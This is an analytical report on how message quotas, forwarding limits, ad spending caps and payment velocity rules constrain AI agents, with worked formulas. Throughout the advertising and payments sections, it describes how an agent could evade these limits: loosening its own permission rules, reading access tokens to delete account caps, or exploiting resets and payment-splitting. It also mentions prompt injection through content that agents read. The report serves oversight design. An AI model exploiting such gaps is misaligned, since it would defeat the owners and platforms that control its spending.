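In October 2025, WhatsApp announced a test of a monthly limit on messages to people who haven't replied. It was trying out different limits in several countries and planned to warn users who were close to theirs, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). Mendes's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies* gives the example of a user who sends three messages to someone they met at a conference. All three count toward the limit unless that person replies, so repeated messages to one person who doesn't reply count the same as messages to several people who don't.

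According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.31.5*, the limit does not apply to existing conversations, and people who have reached it can still answer messages and calls.

To see why this targets unwanted contact better than a plain count, suppose the limit is *L* unanswered messages a month. A sender writes once to each of *N* strangers, and a share *p* of them reply. Only the other *N*(1 − *p*) messages count, so the sender can contact at most

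**N = L / (1 − p)**

strangers. With a limit of 150, a spammer who gets replies from 2% of people can contact 153. Someone organising a reunion, who gets replies from 80%, can contact 750. A plain limit of 150 messages would treat them the same. If the spammer sends three messages to everyone who stays silent, the maximum falls to 51.

The formula assumes that a reply removes earlier messages from the count, as WABetaInfo describes, and that replies arrive before the sender reaches the limit. Dario Betti, head of the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, a trade body, mentions only that a reply exempts the conversation from further counting. If earlier messages still count, both senders would have to stop after 150 first messages, though the organiser could continue 120 conversations and the spammer only three.

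Betti notes that WhatsApp can do this without judging the content of messages. That is useful because end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading them. But a reply is an imperfect sign that a message was welcome. Some people want reminders from their dentist but never answer them. Others reply to a message only to ask who sent it or to tell the sender to stop, and the limit as described makes no exception for such replies.

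Senders can also write messages that are more likely to get an answer. Betti advises businesses to ask clear questions and make replying easy. An AI agent can write each stranger a different friendly question at very little cost. This matters most for frauds that develop through conversation, because the people who answer are the ones most likely to lose money, and the limit no longer applies to messages sent to them.

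Betti also warns that companies may move their mass messages to other channels, such as email or text. And the limit does little to protect people who already know the operator. Boyd's agent sent many of its 500 messages to him and his wife, and a similar burst on WhatsApp would mostly go to existing conversations.

WhatsApp was also developing a form for requesting an exception, for reasons such as messaging customers or inviting people to an event. An agent could easily fill in the form, so the form's effect would depend on how carefully WhatsApp checked requests.

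The limit that WhatsApp began to enforce in 2026 seems simpler. *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*, from the Colombian newspaper El Pilón, reports that some users can start only 150 new chats a month, under a gradual rollout that began in September. Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026) gives the same number for personal accounts. It dates the measure to 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with WhatsApp's tests in late 2025, so El Pilón's date is more plausible.

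If a reply doesn't restore part of the allowance, the reunion organiser and the spammer both have to stop at 150 people, and the original design loses its main advantage. The limit is still very low compared with those on other platforms. An agent on X can send direct messages to 15,000 people in 30 days, a hundred times as many. If each new WhatsApp contact wastes at most $5 worth of someone's time, the harm to strangers is at most $750 a month. However, because the count resets monthly, an agent could start 300 chats within minutes around the reset.

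### What forwarding limits did in simulations

The calculations so far count only the people an agent contacts itself, but recipients can pass a message on. WhatsApp once tried to slow this down by reducing the number of chats a user could forward a message to at one time from 20 to five. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of such limits on misinformation.

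The researchers joined public political groups in three countries and collected posts from 60 days before each country's election until 15 days after it. The data covered 414 groups with about 17,500 users in Brazil, 5,839 groups with 363,000 users in India, and 217 groups with 8,400 users in Indonesia. They tracked 784,000 different images, because images usually stay the same as people share them. They also used the groups' shared members to map how a message could travel from one group to another.

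They then simulated the spread of a message with a model from epidemiology, in which a susceptible person hasn't seen the message, an exposed person has received it in a group, and an infected person has shared it. Each simulation began with one randomly chosen user, who sent the message to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups became exposed, and each then had some chance of sharing it under the same limit. The researchers compared limits of five, 20 and 256 groups; 256 was the maximum for WhatsApp's broadcast lists.

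Exposure grew quickly under all three limits, and a message could spread through the entire network within 60 rounds of the simulation. Lower limits slowed the spread by a factor of about ten, whatever the chance of sharing. In their conclusion, de Freitas Melo and colleagues write that the delay could be up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. But highly viral messages still reached the whole network quickly.

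They also used the intervals between posts in their data to estimate how long a message would take to spread in real time. With a limit of five groups and a 10% chance of sharing, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes under one set of assumptions. In Brazil it reached about half the users in two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach over 80%. More than half of repeat posts in the Indian data came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with a fifth in the other two countries. When the researchers looked into this, they found more automated, spam-like posting in India. AI agents that share messages automatically could speed up the spread similarly.

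A lower forwarding limit can slow a message without stopping it, because the spread dies out only if each sharer produces fewer than one new sharer on average. WhatsApp groups could then have 256 members, so forwarding a message to five full groups reached up to 1,280 people. If, for example, one recipient in 500 does the same, each sharer produces about 2.6 new sharers, and the message keeps spreading. With a limit of 20 groups, the number would be about 10.

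For a less interesting message, which only one recipient in 2,000 forwards, the limit does determine whether the message keeps spreading. Each sharer produces about 0.6 new sharers with a limit of five and about 2.6 with a limit of 20. These figures are too high for real networks, where many groups are smaller and share members, but the same reasoning applies.

A delay also helps if someone uses it to intervene. De Freitas Melo and colleagues identify a period around the fiftieth round when many people have seen a message but few have shared it. WhatsApp could prevent most of the remaining spread by disabling forwarding for that message then. They suggest temporarily restricting suspicious users and content, especially during elections.

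The study simulated the rule's effect rather than comparing real sharing before and after the change. It also covered only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private.

The study relied on a maximum group size that WhatsApp has since raised, to 1,024 in 2022 and to 1,500 in November 2026, according to Crónica Viva's *Chats grupales y comunidades* (2026). Forwarding a message to five full groups would now reach 7,500 people, compared with 5,120 for 20 full groups in 2019. Larger groups can therefore cancel out the whole reduction in maximum reach from lowering the forwarding limit from 20 to five.

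### Why a post quota doesn't limit the audience

On X, how many people see a post depends little on how often its author posts. Ranking software chooses which posts appear in people's feeds, including posts from accounts they don't follow, and users can repost what they see. An account that makes fifty posts may therefore reach nobody or millions of people.

Suppose a post first reaches *n* people, and each viewer leads on average to *R* further viewers by reposting it or by prompting the ranking software to show it more widely. If *R* is below one, the expected audience is

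**n + nR + nR² + … = n / (1 − R)**

A post with 200 initial viewers reaches 400 people in total if each viewer leads to an average of 0.5 more (*R* = 0.5), and 2,000 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above one, the audience keeps growing until people lose interest or most of those who might see the post have seen it. A post quota doesn't change the number of initial viewers per post or *R*. An agent that publishes 1,500 posts in a month with 20 viewers each gets 30,000 views, while a single post that a million people see gets about 33 times as many.

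The quota does limit the number of attempts. If each post has a one in 10,000 chance of spreading widely, an account that publishes 50 posts a day, or 1,500 a month, has about a 14% chance of at least one success that month. At the old limit of 2,400 a day, or 72,000 a month, it would almost certainly succeed, with about seven successes on average. The lower limit therefore has the most effect on agents that publish many poor posts in the hope that one spreads, and much less on an agent that can tell in advance which 50 posts are likely to spread.

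Success was also very uneven in the WhatsApp data, where nearly 80% of the images appeared only once and a few appeared more than 100 times. When a small share of posts gets most of the attention, the average number of viewers is a poor guide to the harm one post might do.

It is also unclear whether reposts count toward X's new limit. Under the old help page, reposts counted as posts, so they used up an agent's allowance. The current page limits "original posts" and replies, and no longer mentions reposts. If X has stopped counting them, an agent could publish its 50 posts and then keep reposting other people's.

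A platform that wants to limit how many people see a post has to restrict its distribution. X could stop recommending a suspicious post or prevent people from reposting it, much as de Freitas Melo and colleagues proposed for forwarding on WhatsApp. This would work on the first post as well as the fiftieth, but only if X could recognise which posts are harmful.

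## Advertising spend limits

A limit on advertising spend also limits the audience, because the platform charges for showings or clicks. If a thousand showings cost $5, an agent with $100 can buy at most 20,000 showings. A post quota, by contrast, doesn't limit how many people see each post.

Several limits apply to an advertising account at once. The customer sets a budget for each campaign and sometimes a cap on the whole account. The platform decides how much credit to give, when to collect payment, and whether a new or suspicious account needs a lower spending limit.

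### What a $50 budget allows

An advertiser who sets an average daily budget of $50 for a Google campaign may pay up to $100 on a single day, because Google spends more on busy days and less on quiet ones. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns have a daily limit of twice the average daily budget and a monthly limit of 30.4 times that budget (the average month has 30.4 days). For a $50 budget, the monthly limit is $1,520.

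Google's systems occasionally stop the ads too late, but the advertiser still pays no more than the limit. If a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, the advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the rest. The ads can therefore reach more people than the limit would pay for.

At $100 a day, the campaign would reach $1,520 on the sixteenth day. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* explains that the ads then stop until the limit resets on the first of the next month. As with other fixed windows, the reset allows heavy spending just before and just after it. A campaign that spent almost nothing in early November could spend $100 a day for the last 15 days of that month and the first 15 of December, or $3,000 in 30 days. However, Google's software controls the rate of spending, so an agent can't choose to spend this way.

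Instead of a daily budget, customers can set a total budget for a campaign lasting between three and 90 days. Google's *How budget changes take effect* describes this total as a hard cap, but it has no daily limit, so the campaign could spend much of it in a few days. A fixed total is still safer than a daily budget for an unmonitored agent, because the maximum spend doesn't grow the longer a problem goes unnoticed.

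### Changing the budget

If the budget changes during the day, Google bases that day's limit on the highest figure. In its example, an advertiser raises a $10 budget to $50 and then lowers it to $5, and the day's limit is $100. If an agent mistakenly raised a $50 budget to $5,000 and corrected it an hour later, the day's limit would be $10,000. The campaign would probably spend far less, since Google adjusts spending to the lower budget after the correction, but the limit would no longer prevent a large bill.

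The monthly limit works differently. After a change, Google adds the money already spent to the new daily budget multiplied by the days left in the month, including the current one:

**monthly limit = spent so far + new daily budget × days left**

Suppose a campaign with a $50 daily budget has spent $1,500 by the end of 15 November, leaving $20 under its monthly limit. On the 16th, an agent raises the daily budget to $51. The new monthly limit is $1,500 + $51 × 15 = $2,265, so the $1 increase makes another $745 available. Moving the campaign's end date also counts as a budget change. An agent that regularly makes small adjustments could therefore keep raising the monthly limit without anyone deciding to spend more.

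An agent that can edit the budget can raise a $50 cap to $5,000. Budgets also apply to each campaign separately, so an agent that can create campaigns could start ten more at $50 each. The cap still limits the loss from other mistakes, such as choosing search terms that attract expensive, useless clicks.

### Limits on the whole account

Meta lets customers cap spending across an entire advertising account, which separate campaign budgets don't do. When spending reaches the cap, all the account's ads stop, according to Meta's *Ad Account*, a guide for developers. The cap doesn't renew each day or month. If nobody checked on an agent for three calendar months, it could spend no more than $1,500 on a Meta account with a $1,500 cap, but could spend $4,560 on a single Google campaign budgeted at $50 a day.

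However, the guide shows how a program with the right permissions can raise the cap, reset the recorded spending to zero or delete the cap, each with a single request.

Whether an account pays before or after its ads run also affects how much an agent can spend. A prepaid account can spend only its balance, so the balance is a firm limit if the agent can't add money. Other accounts pay after the ads have run, often when the unpaid amount reaches a billing threshold and the platform charges the customer's card. With a $500 threshold, an agent that spends $10,000 causes 20 charges, and the ads continue as long as the card accepts the charges. Each charge gives the cardholder a chance to notice a problem, but the threshold limits only how much the customer owes at one time, not the total spent.

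Large advertisers may have a credit line and pay by invoice. Meta can attach a business's new advertising accounts to the business's existing credit line, so opening more accounts doesn't necessarily add credit. But a line large enough for a whole company's advertising will usually be much larger than one agent needs.

Advertisers can't change the spending limits that platforms impose on accounts they don't yet trust. Jon Loomer Digital, which trains Meta advertisers, reports in *Daily Spending Limits Stop Your Ads* that Meta may set a daily limit on a new account, page or app, and that advertisers often report a $50 limit. Meta may also limit accounts that have broken its rules or drawn complaints from users. Jon Loomer Digital found no published amount and suggests that advertisers work out their limit from where their spending stops each day.

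Google limits the daily spending of some accounts that haven't verified their identity or that look suspicious, and this limit overrides any campaign budget. Google reviews identity documents within about seven business days and may lift the limit a day after successful verification. Some customers who pay by direct debit face a separate daily limit. Google's *About direct debit daily spending limits* says these customers can expect the limit to end after about eight weeks if Google finds the account safe.

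| Limit | Who sets it | Most it allows | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google daily budget of $50 | Customer | $100 a day, $1,520 a month for most campaigns | Anyone who can edit the campaign |
| Google campaign total | Customer | The total, over 3 to 90 days | Anyone who can edit the campaign |
| Meta account cap | Customer | The amount set, until someone resets it | Anyone who can edit the account |
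| Prepaid balance | Customer | The balance | Anyone who can add money |
| Credit line | Platform | The agreed credit | Platform |
| Limit on an untrusted account | Platform | Often unpublished; reportedly $50 a day on Meta | Platform |

As with email, the limits on untrusted accounts do little to restrain an established customer's new agent.

### What agents can do in an advertising account

On 29 April 2026, Meta began letting outside AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT create and edit campaigns directly, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app, cutting integration code to zero*. These systems connect through an MCP server, which gives AI agents access to a service's functions through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In July, Levitan and Patel (2026) announced in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that any developer with a Meta app could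 use the server.

According to Meta's *Ad creation and management*, new campaigns start paused, and the program in which the agent runs asks the user to confirm before activating them. This default is useful because a paused campaign spends nothing. But an agent can also edit campaigns that are already running, and Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* lists budgets among the things Claude can update on request. The paused default doesn't stop an agent from raising a live campaign's budget from $50 to $5,000, because that change requires no activation.

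Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a mostly automated check of an ad's content before it runs. Changing the text, picture or target audience triggers another review, but changing the budget doesn't, according to Meta's *Best Practices*. An ad approved with a $50 budget can therefore be given a larger one and reach a hundred times as many people without another review. Meta also limits how often programs may create or edit campaigns, but those limits count requests, and a program can change a budget with a single request.

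Meta offers a control for agents. An account's owner can set rules that let an agent read performance data but prevent it from changing budgets, campaigns or ads. The owner can also require the agent to get approval at first and loosen the rules later. Since September 2026, developers have been able to set these rules through software across many accounts. This helps an agency with hundreds of clients, but an agent that can reach that software could loosen its own rules, just as it could raise a budget it can edit.

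The tools Meta listed in July 2026 don't include one for changing the account cap. An operator could therefore set a $1,000 cap themselves and give the agent only those tools. An agent that can also run its own code is harder to contain. Meta's *Get started* describes connecting with an access token, a digital key that grants permission to manage ads. If the agent can read the token, it may be able to send requests to Meta's ordinary advertising interface, including one that deletes the cap.

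Meta warns that an agent following malicious instructions hidden in something it has read can use every permission it has. It advises against giving write access to agents that process untrusted material. That advice is hard to follow in advertising, where an agent may need to read customer comments and competitors' websites. Meta's own toolset includes a tool for searching other companies' public ads, which contain text written by strangers.

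Google's official server for connecting agents to ad accounts is read-only in the current release, according to Google's *MCP server*, so an agent using it can report that a campaign is overspending but can't change the budget. Google also offers a companion tool that helps coding agents write scripts for changing accounts, and an agent with permission to run those scripts could still raise a budget.

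Amazon Ads goes further than Google, with tools that can launch campaigns and create accounts. An operator who caps spending on one account would also need to keep the agent from opening another.

Google requires a second administrator to approve some sensitive changes, but not budget changes, according to the advertising agency Common Thread Collective. Google's *Multi-party approvals* lists the actions it supports for software as inviting users, removing them and changing their access. *Google Ads Is Tightening Account Security*, by the agency JumpFly, also includes some billing changes. Google could help control an agent's spending by extending the rule to large budget increases, so that an agent could raise a budget from $50 to $60 alone but would need a person's consent to raise it to $5,000.

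### Hijacked accounts

Thefts of advertising accounts show how much someone with broad permissions can spend before the owner regains control. Thieves often target manager accounts, which let an agency run many clients' advertising from one login. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC takeover attacks are rising* reports that thieves can spend tens of thousands of dollars within hours.

AdExchanger's *Google Ad Buyers Are (Still) Being Duped By Sophisticated Account Takeover Scams* reports that three agencies said thieves had taken over their accounts between August and October 2025. Two said they had lost millions of dollars. The third said it had lost less than $1 million because its daily budgets were relatively low, in the tens of thousands of dollars.

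That is some evidence that budgets can limit losses even when an intruder could raise them. The hijackers may have left the budgets alone to avoid attention. One victim of an earlier wave of attacks said the new campaigns were "effectively camouflaged as our own campaigns", according to AdExchanger's *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers*. A sudden jump from $20,000 to $200,000 a day would have exposed them. An agent that has misunderstood its task would not have this reason to leave the budgets alone. Even without an increase, the budgets allowed a very large loss. With a daily budget of $20,000, Google's rule permits spending of $40,000 a day, which adds up to $1 million in 25 days.

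In another attack, the hackers spent only about $100. Reva Minkoff, who runs a marketing agency, describes in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC hacked?* how hackers entered the agency's manager account on 5 January 2026. They removed the staff's access, started campaigns in a few clients' accounts and tried to charge half a million dollars to the cards on two other accounts, which weren't running ads. The card companies rejected the charges as suspicious. The hackers lost access within eight hours, but the agency took more than a week to get back in.

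An advertising budget could not have stopped those two charges, because they weren't for advertising that had already run. Payment checks prevented the largest loss, and quick detection probably kept the rest small. Minkoff, who had heard of companies losing hundreds of thousands of dollars in similar attacks, also credits the agency's use of cards and invoices instead of bank accounts. Clients who paid by invoice were never charged, because the agency found the fraudulent spending before the bills went out.

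A similar attack hit Shop Marketing Pros, an agency for car repair shops, on 16 December 2025. The hijacker compromised 230 shops' advertising accounts and left the victims with view-only access, according to Modern Tire Dealer's *Shop Marketing Pros Reports Google Ads Breach* (2026). In the podcast episode *The Great Google Ads Hack of 2025* (2026), Hallie Wasinger and the agency's founder, Brian Walker, describe eight days of lost access, fraudulent campaigns and attempts to "preload" accounts with $500,000. Preloading would have used a stolen card to buy advertising credit, so a prepaid balance offers little protection if the intruder can top it up.

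People carried out these thefts, and one witness to the earlier wave thought the new campaigns showed human judgement as well as automation. An agent with administrator access would have the same powers and could work on all 230 accounts at once, whereas the January hackers started campaigns in only a few.

### Whom spend limits protect

A campaign budget protects the person who pays for the ads. If a well-meaning operator's agent writes a misleading ad, the budget also limits how many people see it. It doesn't restrain a fraudster, who can set it as high as the fraud requires.

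People who see ads depend on the platform to turn away fraudulent advertisers. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta. The company had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices.

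A high threshold for bans helps protect honest advertisers. If Meta banned 100 advertisers who were each 90% likely to be fraudsters, it would expect to ban ten honest ones. But if it banned none of them, about 90 fraudsters could keep advertising. A low spending limit would be a compromise, since honest advertisers could keep running some ads while Meta checked them.

The documents also describe strong financial reasons not to act quickly. Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham report that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while it earned $3.5 billion every six months from one group of scam ads alone. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* identifies these as high-risk ads, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. If scams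 and banned goods still brought in about 10% of revenue, the limit would have let the team remove less than a sixtieth of that income.

Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a newer figure, according to Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (2025). Meta also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months, and that it had removed over 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The documents show that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams. The fall in reports is encouraging, though it could partly mean that users had stopped reporting scam ads they saw. The number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the ads before they were removed.

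According to leaked figures reported in exchange4media's *Meta's 10% annual revenue comes from scam ads* (2025), Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads that it showed 15 billion times a day, or about $1.28 per thousand showings. At that rate, a rough estimate is that an account limited to $50 a day could spend $1,500 in 30 days and buy about 1.17 million showings.

Suppose one showing in 10,000 leads to a victim who loses $500. The ads would produce about 117 victims and losses of $58,500, or 39 times the money spent on them. If each victim lost $5,000, the losses would rise to $585,000 under exactly the same spending limit. In general,

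**losses = money spent ÷ price per showing × share of showings that lead to a loss × average loss**

A spend limit caps only the advertiser's budget, not the number of times the ads are shown. Charging suspected fraudsters double would halve the showings, and therefore the losses, if the budget stayed the same. But at $500 per victim, the fraudster would still take in almost 20 times the cost of the ads and could easily afford a larger budget. At the original price, one victim in every 390,000 showings would cover the cost of the ads.

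A hijacker doesn't need to pay for the ads. In the Google cases, thieves used their victims' money to buy ads that led to further thefts. Google may later return some of the money to the advertiser as advertising credit, but none of that credit goes to people who lost money after clicking on the ads.

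## Payment velocity checks and value caps

A bank can decline a payment even when the card details are correct and the customer has enough money. One common reason is a velocity check, which declines or flags transactions when their number or total value in a period is too high. Shops, payment processors and card networks can run their own checks on the same purchase.

The bank chooses a key to tally payments by, such as the card, device, address or shop. It then counts the transactions that share that key over a recent window, such as the past hour, or adds up their amounts. If the new payment keeps the tally within a threshold, the bank approves it. Otherwise, the bank declines it or asks the customer to authenticate, for instance with a code sent to their phone.

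Suppose a bank allows each card five payments and $500 in any rolling hour, and an agent uses one card four times:

| Time | Amount | Payments in the past hour | Total in the past hour | Count rule (5) | Sum rule ($500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $120 | 1 | $120 | Pass | Pass |
| 10:10 | $90 | 2 | $210 | Pass | Pass |
| 10:20 | $200 | 3 | $410 | Pass | Pass |
| 10:30 | $150 | 4 | $560 | Pass | Fail |

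The fourth payment passes the count rule but breaks the sum rule. In a series of six $5 purchases, the sixth would break the count rule even though the $30 total would pass the sum rule.

A count rule limits spending only if there is also a maximum for each payment, since five payments could come to $25 or $25,000. If the bank allows *n* payments of at most *a* each, and a total of *S*, the most an agent can spend in one window is

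**the smaller of n × a and S**

If each payment were capped at $80, the count rule in the example would hold spending to $400, so the agent would never reach the $500 limit.

A short window limits bursts much better than it limits steady spending. An agent that spends $500 every hour never breaks the sum rule, but it could spend $12,000 in a day and $360,000 in 30 days. On most cards, the credit limit or the bank balance would run out first.

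### Small payments in Europe

Banks in the EU must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments. The customer has to provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip strong customer authentication for small online payments. Its chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* limits each exempt payment to €30. The customer's previous payments since they last authenticated must also either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

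Because the rule counts only previous payments, an agent can spend more than €100 without authentication. If the bank limits the total, the agent could make three payments of €30 and one of €10, bringing the total to exactly €100, and then pay another €30, for €130 in all. If the bank limits the number of payments, the agent could make six payments of €30, because the five before the last one don't exceed the limit, and the largest loss is €180.

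The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, prefers banks to choose one of the two counters in advance. According to its *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*, a bank that decides payment by payment must check both and authenticate as soon as the customer reaches either limit. This lowers the maximum to just under €130. EBA explains elsewhere that the customer's bank also makes the final decision on whether to allow the exemption, so it can demand authentication for the first €5.

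This limit resets when someone authenticates a payment with the card, not at midnight or after 24 hours. Until then, an agent that can't authenticate payments itself can spend at most €180, however long its owner takes to notice. But the owner's own authenticated online purchases with the same card reset the limit, so an owner who makes one every day could lose about €5,400 in 30 days.

An agent gets no separate allowance when someone else uses it on the account holder's behalf. EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* says that banks should not calculate separate limits for people authorised to act for the account holder, but should count each payment instrument separately. An agent with access to three of its owner's cards could therefore spend €540.

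Digital copies of a card might increase this further. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* allows €50 per contactless payment in shops. For these payments, EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* treats a plastic card and its digital version on a phone as separate instruments. If banks applied the same reasoning to online credentials made for agents, each new credential would add another €180.

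### What newer EU law would change

The EU is replacing its payment law. The Council of the EU (2026) agreed a compromise text that sets no euro amounts for small payments and leaves the exemptions to new EBA standards. These can take account of the risk of fraud, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, the new standards will replace those of 2018 and may set different thresholds for consumers and businesses.

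The limits of €30, €100 and five payments will apply for some time yet. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading. Once the law enters into force, the EBA will have a year to submit its draft standards.

The text would affect agents more directly by requiring authentication when a customer remotely creates a payment token (a substitute for the card number) or raises the token's spending limit. An agent with a payment token would then need its owner's authentication to raise the limit, unlike an agent that can edit its own advertising budget. This requirement offers little protection if the agent can also read the owner's security codes and unlock their banking app.

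These limits do not cover payments that a merchant collects under an earlier agreement. The customer authenticates when setting up the agreement remotely, and the merchant can then take payments without further authentication. If an owner approves a subscription that their agent has chosen badly, the charges can exceed €180 without a new check.

The Council of the EU cites a European Commission evaluation that found strong customer authentication had been "highly successful in reducing fraud". The Commission was judging a rule it had itself proposed, and the Council's text gives no figure for the reduction. The finding concerns authentication in general, so it doesn't show whether €30 is the right threshold for requiring it.

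### Mass testing of stolen cards

People who steal or guess card numbers can find out which ones work by trying large numbers of them in online shops, a practice known as card testing or enumeration. A velocity check that counts attempts per card won't detect this, because a thief who tries 1,000 cards may use each only once. A check that counts attempts per shop or per device would count all 1,000.

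A check that counts only successful payments would miss most card testing, because most guessed card numbers don't work. Counting only successes does make sense for a limit on losses. For the European small-payment limits, the EBA lets banks choose whether to count failed payments.

The card network Visa counts both approved and declined attempts. Under Visa (2025), a merchant is in breach only if at least 300,000 of its authorisation requests are card tests and these make up at least 20% of all its requests. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* adds that the count is monthly. The payment firm Solidgate explains that a Visa scoring system identifies the tests by looking for patterns of brute-force guessing.

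| Merchant's requests in a month | Card tests among them | Share | Crosses both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299,000 | 299,000 | 100% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30% | Yes |
| 10,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 19% | No |

The thresholds therefore show whether card testing at a merchant is both very common and a large part of its traffic. They don't measure how much money thieves have taken or how many tests one person has made. Visa's minimum of 300,000 tests a month is about seven a minute. Someone who used an agent to spread that many tests evenly over 100 shops would make 3,000 at each, or 1% of the minimum. If one test in 100 found a working card, and thieves took $200 from each card, the losses would total $600,000.

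Visa's rule works mainly by giving others a reason to act sooner. It requires acquirers, the firms that process merchants' card payments, to take steps to keep merchants below the thresholds. Solidgate lists fees and the closure of merchant accounts among the possible penalties. To avoid these, a merchant can limit each device to a few attempts an hour, which would stop a careless tester long before 300,000 attempts.

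Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose by 25% in six months, and by 40% in the United States. These are Visa's own figures, from an article that also promotes its security products. They don't separate AI agents from the simple scripts that can also test cards, so they provide little evidence of how much agents have added to the problem.

### Caps on fast transfers

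In the EU, the money from an instant transfer must be available to the recipient within ten seconds of the order, which leaves the bank very little time to stop it. Under the new EU text, a bank that suspects fraud in an ordinary transfer should contact the payer before deciding whether to refuse it. The Council exempts instant transfers because there isn't time, so the bank must rely on its monitoring system and whatever else it already knows. A value cap limits the loss when that system misses a fraud.

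Brazil applies such caps to Pix, the instant payment service run by its central bank. A limit of 1,000 reais (R$1,000) on night-time transfers between individuals, including very small businesses, took effect on 4 October 2021, according to *O Pix e outros meios de pagamento digitais* (2021). The resolution by Banco Central do Brasil applies the limit to the total from each account. This makes it a sum rule, so an agent can't send more by splitting the money into smaller transfers. If nobody noticed for 30 nights, the agent could send R$30,000 from one account, plus whatever the daytime limit allowed.

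Customers can ask for a higher limit, but the 2021 rules introduced a waiting period before an increase takes effect. The delay helps protect against an agent that can change account settings, because it gives the owner time to notice the request. Google has no such delay for increases to advertising budgets.

A second cap applies to new devices. Since 1 November 2024, customers have been able to send at most R$200 per transfer and R$1,000 a day from a new phone or computer until they register it with their bank, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Banco Central do Brasil (BCB) Introduces Security Rules for Pix Transactions*. The central bank wanted to make it harder for fraudsters to use a device other than the customer's own, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024).

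A thief who has a victim's password but not their phone could therefore make five transfers of R$200 a day. The same cap would apply to an agent on a newly rented server. But an agent that uses its owner's registered phone gets the normal limit from the start, much as an untested agent inherits the full sending quota of an old email account.

Limits for particular recipients can fit an agent's task more closely. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), in force since October 2026, lets customers register recipients for individual daily limits. A company could let its agent pay R$50,000 a day to a regular supplier and R$200 to anyone else. If a stranger tricked the agent with a false invoice, the loss would be at most R$200 a day, although the agent could still overpay the supplier. The bank decides whether to grant a request for a higher general limit.

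Banco Central do Brasil also limits use of the directory that links Pix keys, such as phone numbers, to accounts. In 2026, it gave each user a token bucket with a capacity of 1,000 and a refill rate of two tokens a minute. By the earlier formula, a user can use at most 1,000 + 2 × 1,440 = 3,880 tokens in a day. This limit slows anyone trying to collect account details in bulk before attempting fraud, much as a limit on card testing does.

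It is unclear how much the Pix caps have reduced fraud. João Manoel Pinho de Mello, a director of the central bank, predicted in 2021 that the night-time limit and the measures introduced with it would reduce fraud and discourage crime. Even if night-time fraud fell afterwards, the cause would be hard to identify, because several measures began together and thieves could have moved to the daytime. A better test would compare losses at different hours before and after the change, and check whether daytime losses rose.

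The maximum loss doesn't depend on that evidence. If the bank enforces the cap, nobody can take more than R$1,000 from an account by Pix in one night unless the customer has a higher limit. But a gang that can't take R$10,000 from one victim may take R$1,000 from each of ten, in which case the cap protects individual victims without reducing the total stolen.

### Wallets without an intermediary

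Someone who keeps cryptocurrency in their own wallet signs transfers with a private key, a secret number that proves control of the money. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money. The transfer doesn't have to go through a bank that might count transfers or add up their amounts. An agent with the key to a wallet containing $50,000 can send all of it to a stranger in one transaction, and usually nobody can reverse it.

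Companies that hold cryptocurrency for their customers can still apply velocity checks as banks do. An owner who holds their own can give the agent a separate wallet with only $100 in it, which works like a prepaid advertising balance. Some wallets are programs that can enforce a daily limit. But the owner has to arrange these protections, whereas a Pix customer gets the night-time cap by default.

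The new EU text would leave some of this gap in place. It exempts payments in electronic money tokens (digital tokens tied to an official currency) from the service that checks whether a recipient's name matches their account. The Council's reasons are that the checks are expensive and that token payments are still less common than ordinary ones. The second reason would weaken if agents began to use these tokens widely.

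### Payment credentials for agents

An owner who gives an agent their card number lets it spend as much as the bank will approve. Payment firms now offer credentials with narrower permissions. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, by Visa's risk officer Lobo (2025), describes Visa's system, in which the customer sets conditions, such as permission to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100. Visa replaces the card details with a token that only one authorised agent can use, and its network checks each purchase against the conditions. Lobo gives no figures on how well these controls work.

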